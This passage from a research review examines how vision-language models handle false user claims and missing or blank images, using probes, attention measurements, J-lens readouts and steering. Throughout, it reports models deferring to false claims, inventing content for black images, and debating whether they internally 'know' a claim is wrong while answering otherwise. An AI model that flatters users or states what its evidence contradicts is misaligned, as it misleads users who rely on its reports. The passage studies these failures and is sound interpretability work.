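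*Reading and editing the visual workspace of a vision-language model*, a forum post from July 2026, reports an even wider gap on the same model. It uses the J-lens, or Jacobian lens, which the AI company Anthropic had developed for language models. To get around the mismatch in format that limits a plain layer readout, the J-lens first passes the middle layer's state through an average Jacobian $\bar{J}_\ell$, a matrix that records how small changes at layer $\ell$ alter the model's later states, averaged over many inputs:

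$$W_U \bar{J}_\ell h_\ell$$

A word scores high if a state like this one usually makes the model more likely to produce that word, either next or later.

The author applied the lens to the image tokens of 39 photos from 13 categories and ranked the model's 32,000 vocabulary words. Objects in the photo had a median rank of 16. Absent objects had a median rank of 111 if the question named them and 430 if it didn't. A plain layer readout gives the same order (about 11, 282 and 3,142), so the order doesn't depend on the new lens. The question came before the photo in these tests, so naming an object could change the states at the image tokens.

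When asked whether an absent object such as a lamp was in the photo, LLaVA-1.5 said yes all 39 times, and it did the same when the object was present. But when the question offered a choice ("a lamp or a dog?"), with each pair asked in both orders, the model named the right object in 75 of 78 cases. Of the other three answers, two were "Dalmatian" for a dog and one was "car" for a phone.

These results don't fit late-layer override well, because the model didn't form a correct "no" and then override it. At the answer position, the preference for "yes" over "no" began to climb around layer 13, peaked around layer 20 and remained positive to the end. The curve looked almost the same whether or not the object was in the photo. The post attributes this to the model's general tendency to say yes, which outweighs the visual evidence.

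It is less clear whether the model noticed that the lamp was *missing*. To choose "dog" over "lamp", it only needs more support for the dog. A low rank for "lamp" at the image tokens also shows only that the model has little evidence of a lamp, not that it has a state marking the lamp as absent. Kim and colleagues' units are better evidence of such a state, because they become more active when a word has no match.

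The 39 out of 39 is also suspicious, because the same model rejected nearly nine in ten random absent objects when asked a similar question in Kim and colleagues' tests. Putting the question before the photo may have made LLaVA-1.5 unusually likely to say yes. This is one forum post about one older model, and the author used AI assistance to write the code and the results, so the exact numbers need replication.

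The post also reports edits to the hidden states. The lens gives one direction for "dog" and another for "cat", and the edit swaps how much of each is present at the prompt and image tokens. An exact swap left the two animals about tied. At 1.25 to 1.5 times that strength, the model described a Dalmatian on grass as a cat but kept the black and white spots. Replacing "car" with "plane" added a sky and a plane to the description, but the white car remained in front of the plane. Swapping two words unrelated to the photo had no effect, and changing a dog did not affect the cup beside it.

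These edits are good evidence that the states at the input affect which objects the model describes. The author didn't test whether strengthening the evidence that a lamp is absent would make the model answer "no".

### Probes for existence in newer models

The yes/no questions above don't presuppose that the object is there. *From Routing Signals to Selective Review* comes closer to the bench message, with questions like "What color is the dog?" about photos edited to remove the dog. It tests two mixture-of-experts models, Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B. Each layer of such a model has many parallel feed-forward blocks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them.

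Qwen's answers were acceptable for only 37% of the removed objects in a hand-checked sample. Yet a linear probe on its hidden states at the object's name, averaged over layers, separated removed from present objects with an AUC of 0.998. A probe that used only the router's probabilities reached 0.999. One that used only the word's text embedding, which contains nothing about the photo, scored 0.500. The signal is present by the first layer, where the hidden state alone gives an AUC of 0.995.

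The probe's high AUC could mean that Qwen registers the missing dog almost every time and names a colour anyway. It could also mean that the probe picked up traces of editing, because every photo with an absent object was edited and every photo with a present object was an original. Asking about an object that is still in an edited photo would distinguish these explanations, because a probe for absence should classify that object as present.

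On photos from another dataset, the AUC of the routing probe fell to 0.81 for Qwen and 0.78 for Gemma. Both scores are still far better than guessing. But the cut-off chosen on the first dataset no longer worked for Qwen, because the probe flagged 69% of the present objects as well as 99% of the absent ones.

Despite these doubts, the probe was useful for deciding when to ask again. When it flagged an object, a second prompt told Qwen to check whether that object was in the photo and to say so if it wasn't. On the first dataset, this raised accuracy on removed objects from 37% to 83%, while accuracy on present objects fell by less than one point. A prompt that only told Qwen to look carefully raised accuracy on removed objects to just 39%. Qwen could usually judge correctly whether an object was present when asked to check, but this doesn't establish that it had already made that judgment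 when it named the colour.

Two other 2026 studies disagree about how much hidden states add to a model's own verdict. *CLOSE* (2026) probes the hidden states at the first token of each object a model mentions when describing a photo. The probe separates real objects from invented ones best about halfway through the network. The study also asks the model whether each object is there, and groups the mentions by how likely the model is to say yes. Within these groups, LLaVA-1.5-7B's probability of "yes" separates real from invented objects with AUCs between 0.50 and 0.77. Adding the hidden states raises the AUCs to between 0.65 and 0.86.

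Ma, Yan and Wu (2026), in *Where Does Proposal Selection Fail?*, find no such advantage on public benchmarks for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B. They gave the model a photo and a bare description, such as "the person not wearing a helmet", and trained a verifier to judge from the final hidden state whether the photo contained a match. The negative examples used descriptions taken from other photos. On mismatches of this kind, a system using the verifier handled 88.8% of requests correctly, compared with 84.1% for one using the model's yes/no answer. But the yes/no answer did better on every public benchmark with absent targets. The gap was largest when an attribute in the description had been changed so that nothing in the photo matched it. The yes/no answers rejected 87% to 91% of these descriptions, while the verifiers rejected 33% to 38%.

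The difference may come from the models, since LLaVA-1.5 answers yes so readily that its answers leave plenty of room for improvement, and the Qwen models have less of this problem. It may also come from where the researchers looked, since *CLOSE* examines the middle layers at the object's name and Ma, Yan and Wu examine the last layer at the start of the reply.

The failure on edited attributes matters whichever explanation is right, because a user who describes a brown dog as black makes an error much more like an edited attribute than like a description from another photo. High AUCs for missing objects don't show that models register every false detail.

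### When the whole image is missing

In *To See or To Please*, Hong and Quan (2026) replaced each photo with a black rectangle and kept the question. They tested nine open-weight models on 1,000 questions each, covering object presence, position, counting and more complex reasoning. The questions were written for real photos, so many presuppose things that a black image doesn't show.

Their first score, Latent Anomaly Detection (LAD), measures whether the black image makes the model more likely to say that something is wrong. Let $S(a \mid I, Q)$ be the average log-probability per token of a statement $a$, given image $I$ and question $Q$. Hong and Quan use six statements, including "The image is completely black", and take the largest increase:

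$$\mathrm{LAD} = \max_a \big[ S(a \mid I_{\text{black}}, Q) - S(a \mid I_{\text{photo}}, Q) \big]$$

If the average for that sentence is −5.0 with the photo and −2.0 with the black image, LAD is 3.0, so each token is on average about 20 times more likely with the black image. Hong and Quan count the black image as registered if LAD is above 1.5, a 4.5-fold increase. Because LAD measures an increase, a statement can pass this threshold and still be much less likely than the answer the model gives.

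The second score, the Visual Necessity Score (VNS), measures how much the model's word probabilities depend on the photo:

$$\mathrm{VNS} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big( P(\cdot \mid I_{\text{photo}}, Q) \,\|\, P(\cdot \mid I_{\text{black}}, Q) \big)$$

Suppose "red" has a probability of 0.9 with the photo and 0.2 with the black image, and one other word has the remaining probability in each case. The divergence at that token is $0.9 \ln(0.9/0.2) + 0.1 \ln(0.1/0.8) = 1.15$. Hong and Quan average over the 30% of tokens with the largest divergence and set the threshold at 1.0. A language model (Llama-3.1-70B) then classifies the reply to the black image as a substantive answer or a refusal.

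| Category | LAD | VNS | Reply to the black image | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptual Blindness | 1.5 or less | Not used | Any | 5.6% |
| Language Shortcut | Above 1.5 | 1.0 or less | Any | 18.6% |
| Visual Sycophancy | Above 1.5 | Above 1.0 | Content answer | 28.1% |
| Robust Refusal | Above 1.5 | Above 1.0 | Refuses or reports a blank image | 47.8% |

Sycophancy normally means telling users what they want to hear. Hong and Quan use the word more narrowly, for a model that registers that the image is black and still gives the kind of answer about its content that a user would expect. They call this pattern "split beliefs". Whether it could amount to lying is a separate question. In one of their examples, a model is shown a black image and asked where "these pieces of fruit" were likely purchased. It answers that they came from a grocery store and cites a grocery bag as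 evidence.

Taken together, the models gave content answers to about 47% of the black images, and three fifths of those answers fall under Visual Sycophancy. The models differed greatly from one another. The last column of the next table gives the share that Hong and Quan reported before they corrected an error in their method.

| Model | Answered anyway (Visual Sycophancy) | Refused (Robust Refusal) | Visual Sycophancy before correction |
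|---|---|---|---|
| Pixtral-12B | 71.8% | 8.1% | 79.9% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 40.2% | 18.4% | 58.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 40.1% | 55.2% | 95.3% |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 34.3% | 44.5% | 78.8% |
| Molmo2-4B | 31.9% | 0.1% | 32.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 25.5% | 46.9% | 72.4% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 4.3% | 66.0% | 70.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 3.9% | 92.7% | 96.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.9% | 98.0% | 98.9% |

Pixtral-12B fits this view most clearly. Its average LAD is 3.12, so the black image makes the warning statements much more likely, but only 2 of its 1,000 replies acknowledged that the image was blank. Qwen3-VL-32B has the highest average LAD, 5.32, and almost always refuses to answer. Size doesn't explain the difference, since the larger model answers anyway more often in both the Qwen2.5-VL family (40.1% against 25.5%) and the Llama-3.2-Vision family (48.0% at 90 billion parameters against 34.3% at 11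 billion). Hong and Quan suggest that changes in Qwen3-VL's later training restored refusal, but they can't separate the effect of those changes from other differences between the generations.

### The error in the first count

The earlier versions of the paper classified 75.9% of pairs as Visual Sycophancy and none as Robust Refusal. They counted a pair as sycophancy whenever its Competition Score was positive, without checking whether the reply was a refusal. This score is the average log-probability of the model's own reply minus that of the best warning statement.

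This test was almost certain to find sycophancy. The model chooses the most likely next word each time, so its reply will nearly always be more likely per token than a fixed sentence written by someone else, even if the reply is "The image you provided is completely black". Of the 6,828 pairs that passed the first two thresholds, 6,827 had a positive score, and 4,299 of those were refusals. The mistake was visible in the original results, where Qwen3-VL-32B gave content answers to only 1.1% of the black images but had a sycophancy share of 98.9%.

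Hong and Quan recomputed all their results from their saved records, using the judge's classification of the replies. The sycophancy share fell to 28.1%, and refusals rose from zero to 47.8%. They withdrew their claims that sycophancy is the dominant pattern and that models have lost the ability to refuse. Across the nine models, the rank correlation between accuracy on real photos and the sycophancy share changed from +0.60 to −0.65, so the more accurate models tended to be less sycophantic.

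The error may also have spoiled one of their training experiments. Hong and Quan tried to reduce fabrication in Qwen2.5-VL-7B by training it to prefer its replies to real photos over its replies to black images, using pairs that the old test had labelled as sycophancy. After training, its rate of content answers to black images rose from 45.8% to 99.7%. They conclude that the model memorised the preferred text without using the image more. But in their main test set, about 65% of this model's pairs with the sycophancy label were refusals. If the training set was similar, the experiment mostly taught the model not to report a black image, and the rise would be expected.

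### What the blank image shows

A study with human readers supports the corrected categories. Two people from outside the research team read 150 pairs of replies without seeing the scores or the model names. LAD separated replies that acknowledged a problem with the image from those that didn't, with an AUC of 0.885. VNS separated replies whose final answer had changed or disappeared from those that kept it, with an AUC of 0.749. Among the Visual Sycophancy items on which the readers agreed, 20 of 25 gave a direct answer with no sign that the image was blank. Before the correction, the group also included refusals, and the count was 20 of 45. The sample is small, but it shows that a reader often can't tell from the text that the black image affected the model.

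The internal evidence supports this view less than the probe accuracies suggest. Hong and Quan trained linear probes to distinguish black images from photos, using the hidden state at the last text token. Accuracy at the best layer was at least 99% in all nine models, and in eight of them it was above 99% from the first layer on. A check with random labels on three of the models stayed at chance. But the probe does about as well in Qwen3-VL-32B, which gives content answers to 1.1% of black images, as in Molmo2-4B, which does so for 99.4%. Having this information in the hidden states therefore isn't enough to make a model refuse.

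Molmo2-4B also shows that LAD and the probe measure different things. Hong and Quan place 43% of its pairs under Perceptual Blindness, a category meant for cases where the model doesn't register the blank image, yet its hidden states separate black images from photos almost perfectly. It would be more accurate to say that the hidden states contain the information but that it has little effect on how likely the model is to report it.

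The models may also register only something quite narrow. Nearly all of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's pairs pass the LAD threshold when the only warning statement is "The image is completely black", but 96% fail when it is "I cannot determine the answer from this image". The black image makes the model more likely to describe a black image, but hardly changes how likely it is to say that it can't answer. The same is true for 81% of pairs in Qwen3-VL-8B, yet that model usually refuses, so a model can evidently reach a refusal by describing the image first.

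The 28.1% figure is sensitive to several choices. Raising the VNS threshold from 0.5 to 2.0 lowers it from 35.8% to 14.7%. Replacing the black image with random noise gives 21.5% overall, but the changes for individual models are much larger. Pixtral-12B falls from 71.8% to 33.5%, Qwen2.5-VL-72B falls from 40.1% to 6.9%, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B rises from 25.5% to 46.2%. Some of the content answers also aren't false. In one example, a model answers a question about skis by saying that there are none in the image. This is true of a black image, but the judge counts it as a content answer. Hong and Quan acknowledge that a model can legitimately answer some of the questions from general knowledge.

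They also caution that the probes show only that the hidden states register a blank image. The probes don't show that the model has encoded the correct answer to the question, which a black image usually doesn't supply, or that the signal affects the reply. No user in their experiment pressures the model or insists on anything.

Hong and Quan also paired each question with an unrelated photo that contained none of the objects mentioned. This is closer to the empty bench case, because a real scene conflicts with what the question presupposes. LLaVA-NeXT-7B gave content answers to only 14% of black images but asserted absent objects in 38% of the unrelated photos. The corresponding rates were 1% and 14% for Qwen3-VL-32B, and 40% and 10% for Qwen2.5-VL-72B. A model's handling of blank images may therefore be a poor guide to whether it will accept a dog that isn't on the bench. The four categories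 apply only to blank images, so they don't show whether the models that accepted absent objects in the unrelated photos had registered the mismatch.

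## The view that a false claim weakens the reading of the image

A false claim may interfere with the model's reading of the photo by changing how much of the image reaches the answer, whereas late-layer override assumes that the model first reads the photo correctly. In the bench example, the words "the dog on the bench" would draw some of the model's attention away from the empty seat. The reply would then rest on less visual evidence, and the late layers would have less to suppress. This would help explain CALRD's low repair rate.

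Models seem easier to sway when the visual evidence is weak. In *Pointing to a Llama and Call it a Camel*, Pi, Miao and colleagues (2025) asked models yes/no questions about images, added a user's opinion and measured how often the answer changed. Cutting the images to a sixteenth of their resolution raised this rate from 19.5% to 22.2% in InternVL2-8B and from 18.6% to 22.3% in LLaMA3-LLaVA-Next-8B. Replacing the image with a written description that included the answer lowered the rate from 12.4% to 7.5% in GPT-4o and from 13.1% to 0.1% in InternVL2-Llama3-76B.

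In these experiments, the researchers weakened or strengthened the visual evidence themselves. Whether a *claim* can weaken it is a separate question, and most findings on it come from measurements of attention.

### Dilution and diversion

Each layer has several attention heads, which distribute their attention separately. A head gives every token $j$ a score $s_j$ and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. The image's attention share is then:

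$$\text{share} = \frac{\sum_{i \in \text{image}} e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j \in \text{all tokens}} e^{s_j}}$$

Suppose a user asks "What is on the bench?" and then adds "I'm sure there's a dog." The table gives invented totals of $e^{s}$ for each part of the prompt.

| Case | Image | Question | Claim | Image share | Image ÷ question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No claim | 60 | 40 | none | 60% | 1.5 |
| Claim added, other scores unchanged | 60 | 40 | 50 | 40% | 1.5 |
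| Claim added, image scores lower | 30 | 40 | 50 | 25% | 0.75 |

In the middle row, the head scores the image as it did before, but the image's share falls from 60% to 40% because its 60 units are now part of 150 instead of 100. This is dilution, which any added sentence causes to some degree, even a true one. In the last row, the image's share has also fallen relative to that of the question, which was there before the claim was added. This is diversion, and it requires the claim to have changed some of the states from which the head computes its scores.

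Dilution can still matter, since an attention head outputs a weighted mix of tokens and the image now makes up less of it. But it isn't specific to false claims. To show that a false claim draws attention away from the image, a researcher needs to include a control prompt of the same length with a true claim, and compare attention to the image with attention to other tokens that were already in the prompt.

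Even that comparison can mislead if it averages over heads. Suppose one head gives 80% of its attention to the image and 20% to the question, while another does the reverse. If the claim takes half of the first head's attention and none of the second's, the image's average share falls from 50% to 30% and the question's from 50% to 45%. The image's share falls much more, although the ratio of image to question attention is unchanged within each head.

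### What happens to attention after a claim

Pi and colleagues come closest to separating dilution from diversion. They divided the share of attention that image and text tokens each received after the user's opinion by the share each received before it. At layer 5 the ratio was 0.667 for image tokens and 0.774 for text tokens, and at layer 10 it was 0.587 for image tokens and 0.660 for text tokens. Both shares fell after the opinion, so much of the lost weight presumably went to the words of the opinion.

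The image's share dropped by 33% at layer 5 and 41% at layer 10. If it had lost only as much as the text did, the drops would have been 23% and 34%. Most of the image's loss is therefore a decline it shared with the text, as dilution would produce. The rest could be diversion or an effect of averaging over heads. Pi and colleagues say the image's disadvantage is greatest in the deeper layers, but in their figures the gap between image and text shrinks from layer 5 to layer 10. Their table also omits the model's name and doesn't separate false opinions from true ones.

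In video models, Sethuraman, Khosla and colleagues (2026) found a larger drop in the output token's attention to the video in later layers. Their paper, *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models*, compared a neutral question, such as how many people are in the video, with one that contains a false claim, such as "I can clearly see THREE children running, do you agree?"

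The three models tested were Qwen2-VL-7B before and after instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow users' requests, and the tuned version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The false claim lowered attention to the video at every layer in each model, by an average of 1.9 percentage points in the untuned model and about 5.3 in the tuned ones. In the tuned models, the drop was close to zero in layers 0 to 5 but reached about 15 points by layer 27. Tuning also made Qwen2-VL-7B defer more, lowering the share of false claims it rejected from 37.8% to 29.1%.

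The lack of change in the early layers shows that a claim doesn't reduce attention to the video by the same amount in every layer. It doesn't rule out dilution, because late heads could score the claim's words highly without scoring the video any lower. The two prompts also set different tasks, and counting people may require more attention to the video than agreeing does. Sethuraman and colleagues acknowledge that they had no matching set of true claims and that attention measurements are correlational.

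They also measured how much Qwen2.5-VL-7B's output depends on the video, using the KL divergence on which Hong and Quan's VNS is based. Replacing a real video with a blank one changed the next-word distribution by 4.27 after a neutral prompt, but only by 0.48 after a prompt that pushed towards an answer. With random noise in place of the blank video, the figures were 1.98 and 0.10. Attention to the video at the first output token fell as the wording grew more forceful, from 24.6% for the neutral prompt to 21.6%, 20.1% and 11.8%.

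So under forceful prompts the video has little influence on this model's answer. But late-layer override would give the same result. If the last layers copy the claim, the output doesn't depend on the video, however well the middle layers have encoded it.

In *Benchmarking and Mitigating Sycophancy in Medical Vision Language Models*, Xu, Guo and colleagues (2025) added pressure to questions about medical images, such as an expert's correction or an appeal to consensus. In LLaVA and Qwen models, average attention to the words that applied the pressure rose from 0.045 to 0.076, with the largest shift in layers 10 to 25.

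Xu and colleagues conclude that social cues draw the model's attention away from the image. But they tabulate average attention only for the social text, and rely on plots and heatmaps for the image. Their baseline value of 0.045 is also hard to interpret, because a prompt without pressure contains no social text to attend to.

The study's comparison of countermeasures gives another reason for doubt. Each countermeasure is an added instruction, and resistance is the share of earlier failures in which the model kept its correct answer with the instruction added. The table shows average resistance across all sixteen models.

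| Instruction | Attention to social text | Resistance |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise the objective findings first, then answer from them (VIPER) | 0.052 | 40.6% |
| Focus on the image | 0.053 | 24.9% |
| Reason step by step | 0.054 | 24.5% |
| Act as a confident expert | 0.057 | 35.8% |

How much attention the pressure attracts is evidently a poor guide to how hard it is to resist. The expert role leaves the most attention on the social text but gives the second-highest resistance. It also ranks second in resistance in LLaVA-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B taken separately, so the mismatch doesn't come from models outside the two families in the attention analysis. Mimicry raised attention to the social text by much less than ethical and economic appeals did, yet VIPER restored only 17.7% of the answers lost to mimicry, compared with 55.0% of those lost to the appeals.

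### Raising attention to the image

Testing whether attention to the image affects a model's deference to the user requires an intervention. *Have the Vision-Language Models Lost Confidence?* (Li, Ji and colleagues, ICLR 2025) reports one on MM-SY, a benchmark of 1,500 multiple-choice questions across ten visual tasks. After the model answers correctly, the user pushes for a wrong option in a suggestive, polite or forceful tone. LLaVA-1.5-7B gave in 94.6% of the time on average, while GPT-4V gave in 31% to 57% of the time, depending on the tone. Repeating the pressure up to five times raised the rate by less than five percentage points in the three models tested this way.

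The benchmark also includes the reverse case, in which the model's first answer is wrong and the user suggests the right one. LLaVA-1.5 accepted 98.6% of these corrections. It therefore followed the user almost regardless of what the image showed.

The researchers retrained LLaVA-1.5 with two methods. Adding 1,000 example dialogues to its fine-tuning data cut deference to 25.4%, but also cut acceptance of true corrections to 42.1%. With the other method, training on 10,000 pairs of preferred and rejected replies, the two rates fell to 5.4% and 1.7%.

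Li, Ji and colleagues then trained linear probes on the hidden state at the last token to predict whether each version would defer. By layer 11, all three versions had an AUC of about 0.65. In later layers, the retrained versions scored higher than the original and peaked at 0.745 and 0.754 at layer 31. These probes predict the model's behaviour, not what the photo shows, so they aren't evidence that the model registers a contradiction. The small differences between them also mean little, because if the 800 test dialogues match the benchmark's averages, the original model resisted in only about 43 of them and the version trained on preferences deferred in about 43.

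The retrained versions also attended more to the image, measured as the average attention weight per image token divided by the average per text token. This ratio was similar in all three versions up to layer 15. After that, it was higher in both retrained versions than in the original, and highest in the version that deferred least. Differences in prompt length can't explain this, since every version had the same kind of dialogue. But the comparison is between models rather than between neutral and misleading prompts, so it doesn't show that a false claim lowers attention to the image.

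For the intervention, Li, Ji and colleagues left the model's weights alone and raised the attention score $e$ of every image token:

$$e' = e + \lambda\,|e|$$

In LLaVA-1.5, with $\lambda = 0.9$, a score of 2 becomes 3.8 and a score of −2 becomes −0.2. Both changes multiply the token's $e^{s}$ by about six, so the method amplifies patches with low scores from the head as much as patches with high ones. In InstructBLIP, $\lambda$ is 1.1, which reverses the order of negative scores, because −4 becomes 0.4 while −2 becomes 0.2.

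| Model | Image attention raised in | First answer correct | Accepts false claim | Accepts true correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | No layers | 84.7% | 94.6% | 98.6% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Layers 16–32 | 88.3% | 64.4% | 67.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Layers 1–16 | 26.8% | 27.8% | 1.4% |
| InstructBLIP | No layers | 78.0% | 68.8% | 71.4% |
| InstructBLIP | Layers 16–32 | 69.7% | 59.6% | 62.0% |
| BLIP-2 | No layers | 71.9% | 38.3% | 25.6% |
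| BLIP-2 | Layers 16–32 | 71.5% | 34.3% | 24.5% |

Raising attention to the image in LLaVA-1.5's early layers lowers its accuracy to about chance for four options. Raising it in the later layers cuts deference by 30 points and slightly improves accuracy. This is good evidence that the balance of attention in the later layers affects whether LLaVA-1.5 defers. The effect is much smaller in the other two models.

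This result is weaker evidence that the model reads the image better. A better reading should help it tell false claims from true corrections, but LLaVA-1.5's acceptance of true corrections fell by 32 points, about as much as its acceptance of false claims. In InstructBLIP, both fell by about nine points. A simpler explanation is dilution in reverse. Giving the image more weight leaves less for all of the text, including the user's message, so the message has less influence whether it is right or wrong.

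Li, Ji and colleagues could reply that users can only make true corrections when the model's first answer was wrong. The model may have read those images poorly, and more attention to them could reinforce the error. Repeating the intervention with a blank or unrelated image in the second round would help settle this. If deference fell just as much, the content of the photo couldn't be the reason. Changing single attention heads instead of whole layers would also make the intervention more selective.

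### When the claim comes before the image

In most models, a claim that comes after the image can't change the image tokens' states, only how much later tokens attend to them. If the claim comes first, the image tokens can attend to it, and their states can change.

Song, Lepori and Pavlick (2026), in *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models*, found such changes in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B, which both allow text before the image. They placed a question, such as "What shapes are above the green square?", before a picture of a few coloured shapes. A linear probe on a shape's image tokens could predict whether the question was about that shape. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the probe's accuracy started near 50% in the early layers and peaked in the middle to late ones.

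The probe stayed at chance in every layer with three kinds of control prompt: an empty one, one that correctly described all the shapes, and one that described three shapes that weren't in the picture. Song and colleagues infer that the change comes from having a question to answer, and that mentioning objects isn't enough. But none of the control prompts indicates which shape is the target, so the probe couldn't have beaten chance even if the descriptions had changed the image tokens in some other way. The control therefore can't show whether the description of absent shapes, which is the closest of these prompts to a false claim, altered the tokens.

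Their steering experiment shows how such a change could affect the model's answers. They computed the average difference between a shape's states when the question was about it and when it wasn't, then added this direction to the states of other shapes. When they asked how many green shapes there were and added the direction to a blue cross, the answer went from one to two. When they asked about a shape that wasn't in the picture, adding the direction to a shape that was there could change the answer from "no" to "yes". The interventions succeeded about 60% of the time for counting questions and nearly always for yes/no and spatial questions. Directions computed from the simple pictures also worked on everyday photos.

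Altered image tokens can therefore make a model affirm something that isn't in the image. But the researchers altered the tokens themselves and didn't test whether a user's false claim has the same effect.

The changes that the questions alone produced seem to help the model. In later layers, the image tokens of the shape being asked about encoded its colour and shape more strongly. When Song and colleagues froze those tokens partway through the network, the model's preference for the correct colour over another object's colour weakened. A false claim placed before a photo might distort the visual evidence, but it might also strengthen the evidence against the claim.

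The J-lens results on LLaVA-1.5 are slight evidence that a false claim distorts the model's reading of the image. Naming an absent object before the photo improved that object's rank at the image tokens, but not nearly enough to make it look present.

This kind of recoding also can't explain deference in MM-SY, where the user makes the false claim in the second round. The claim comes after the photo, so it can't change how the image tokens are encoded.

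### Rival to late-layer override, or its mechanism

Weakened reading and late-layer override are competing explanations only if the weakening happens before an answer has formed. If the claim blocks the visual evidence that early, no middle layer will favour the image answer, so there is nothing to override. If the image answer forms first and late heads then shift attention from the image to the claim, that shift produces the override.

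The timing mostly suggests a mechanism for override. In LLaVA-1.5, the retrained versions differ from the original after layer 15, and the intervention works in layers 16 to 32. Li, Cheng and colleagues, who proposed late-layer override, place it at layer 21 in their LLaVA-1.6 example. The drop in attention to video also builds up late. Sethuraman and colleagues class deference to false claims as the model overriding evidence it has encoded, although they didn't probe for that encoding with these claims. The main sign of an earlier effect is the drop that Pi and colleagues found at layers 5 and 10, but dilution could explain most of it.

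A late drop in attention to the image might also be a result of the override rather than its cause. Once the state at the answer position favours "yes", the late heads may attend less to the image as a result. The model also doesn't necessarily lose information when attention drops, as the knockouts in Qwen3-VL-4B showed.

None of these studies tracked both attention and the leading answer, layer by layer, in the same failures. An experimenter could do this on questions that a model answers correctly when asked neutrally, then force the attention heads in the late layers to attend to the image as they did without the claim. If the image answer leads in the middle layers and, with attention restored, still leads at the end, the loss of attention was part of the override. If the image answer doesn't lead at any layer, the claim interfered earlier, and restoring late attention would probably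 not bring the answer back.

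## The view that the conflict registers as uncertainty, not as a hidden answer

On each of the views so far, a model may contain some sign that the text and the image disagree and still go along with the text. Eldagla, ElShafei and Anter (2026) argue in *Uncertainty, Not Concealment* that such a model never settles whether the text is wrong, so it has no verdict to hide. They reject what they call the sycophancy mask hypothesis, that the model knows the text is wrong and hides it. Hong and Quan's term "split beliefs" can suggest this hypothesis.

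Suppose a probe of a model's internal activations can distinguish false claims that a dog is on a bench from true ones, but the model never replies that the bench is empty. The model may have reached the answer "no dog" before a later step blocked it, or the probe may have detected a faint sign of a mismatch that never became an answer. Pressing the model to disclose its answer might work in the first case, but in the second the model needs to make better use of the image or say that it is unsure.

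### Three tests on chest X-rays

Eldagla and colleagues propose three tests. The table gives the predictions they draw from each explanation.

| Test | If the model conceals a verdict | If the conflict is unresolved |
|---|---|---|
| Train a probe to separate matched from mismatched inputs | Above chance | Above chance |
| Steer the model towards its average "mismatched" state | "Contradicts" appears | Only hedging increases |
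| Remove the option to answer "inconclusive" | "Contradicts" appears | It still doesn't appear |

The probe can only establish that there is a signal to explain, so the argument depends on the other two tests.

A medical system retrieves a report and shows it to the model with an X-ray. The model must say whether the image supports the report, contradicts it or is inconclusive, and then give a reason. In the matched condition, 738 X-rays from an Indiana University collection come with their own reports. The three mismatched conditions pair 257 normal X-rays with abnormal reports, 481 abnormal X-rays with normal reports, and 234 abnormal X-rays with the most similar normal report. The percentages below show how often the model gave each verdict on mismatched pairs, as ranges across these three conditions. The probes use the last token's hidden state at the second-to-last layer and exclude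 the 234 pairs with similar reports.

| Model | Contradicts | Supports | Inconclusive | Invalid | Probe AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0 | 21.4–39.3 | 0 | 60.7–78.6 | 0.650 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 0 | 49.4–74.4 | 0 | 25.6–50.6 | 0.647 |
| InternVL2-8B | 0 | 79.0–99.1 | 0.4–14.8 | 0–6.2 | 0.638 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 0 | 99.2–100 | 0–0.8 | 0 | 0.654 |

No model answered "contradicts" on any of the 972 mismatched pairs. For the two LLaVA models this means little, because many of their outputs repeated the template or gave no usable verdict.

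Eldagla and colleagues ran the remaining tests on InternVL2-8B only. To steer the model, they subtracted the average hidden state on matched pairs from the average on mismatched pairs and added the difference in layers 25 to 31. At the highest strength, "supports" fell from 89.8% to 83.1% and "inconclusive" rose from 8.5% to 16.9%. "Contradicts" stayed at zero at every strength. Without the "inconclusive" option, the model answered "contradicts" for 1.3% of matched pairs, 3.0% of normal X-rays with abnormal reports, and none of the abnormal X-rays with normal reports, similar or not.

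Eldagla and colleagues also found slightly less attention from the text to the image on mismatched pairs (AUC 0.438, p = 0.033). Activation patching at the image tokens changed the model's mismatch readout by only 0.010 to 0.015, and the effect peaked at layer 20 and was gone by layer 30. They conclude that when the report conflicts with the image, the model weakens the visual signal, hedges, and follows the text.

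### A rule that ignores the X-ray

The four probes have nearly the same AUC although the models differ a good deal. The make-up of the test set suggests why. The mismatched pairs used for the probes number 257 + 481 = 738, exactly the size of the matched set, and Eldagla and colleagues kept the matched and mismatched versions of each X-ray together when they split the data. So the matched set almost certainly contains the same 738 X-rays, which gives these counts:

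| | Normal report | Abnormal report |
|---|---|---|
| Matched pairs | 257 | 481 |
| Mismatched pairs | 481 | 257 |

A rule that calls every normal report a mismatch, without using the X-ray, catches 481 of the 738 mismatched pairs (65.2%) and wrongly flags 257 of the 738 matched ones (34.8%). Its AUC is (0.652 + 1 − 0.348)/2 = 0.652. The probes' AUCs were between 0.638 and 0.654.

The probes do no better than a rule that needs only the report, so their scores are no evidence that any of these models registers a contradiction. This doesn't prove that the probes learned the rule.

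Eldagla and colleagues call the signal non-trivial because the InternVL2 probe scores 0.638, compared with 0.595 for BiomedCLIP, a model that scores how well a medical image and a text match. The gap of 0.043 is not much larger than the probe's standard deviation across folds, 0.031. The comparison is also uneven because the probe could have learned in training that normal reports are more often the wrong ones in this dataset, while BiomedCLIP's similarity score had no such training.

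A text-only control would have exposed the problem, and Eldagla and colleagues list one as future work. The risk is known in this field. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) gave a medical model only the text of questions about chest X-rays. It answered 55.3% correctly, outscoring two systems that also received the image.

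The imbalance probably affects the steering direction too. Suppose a hidden state is roughly the sum of a part due to the image, a part due to the report and a part due to their combination. Each X-ray appears once on each side of the subtraction, so the image parts cancel. The report parts don't:

$$d \approx 0.30\,(r_{\text{normal}} - r_{\text{abnormal}}) + c$$

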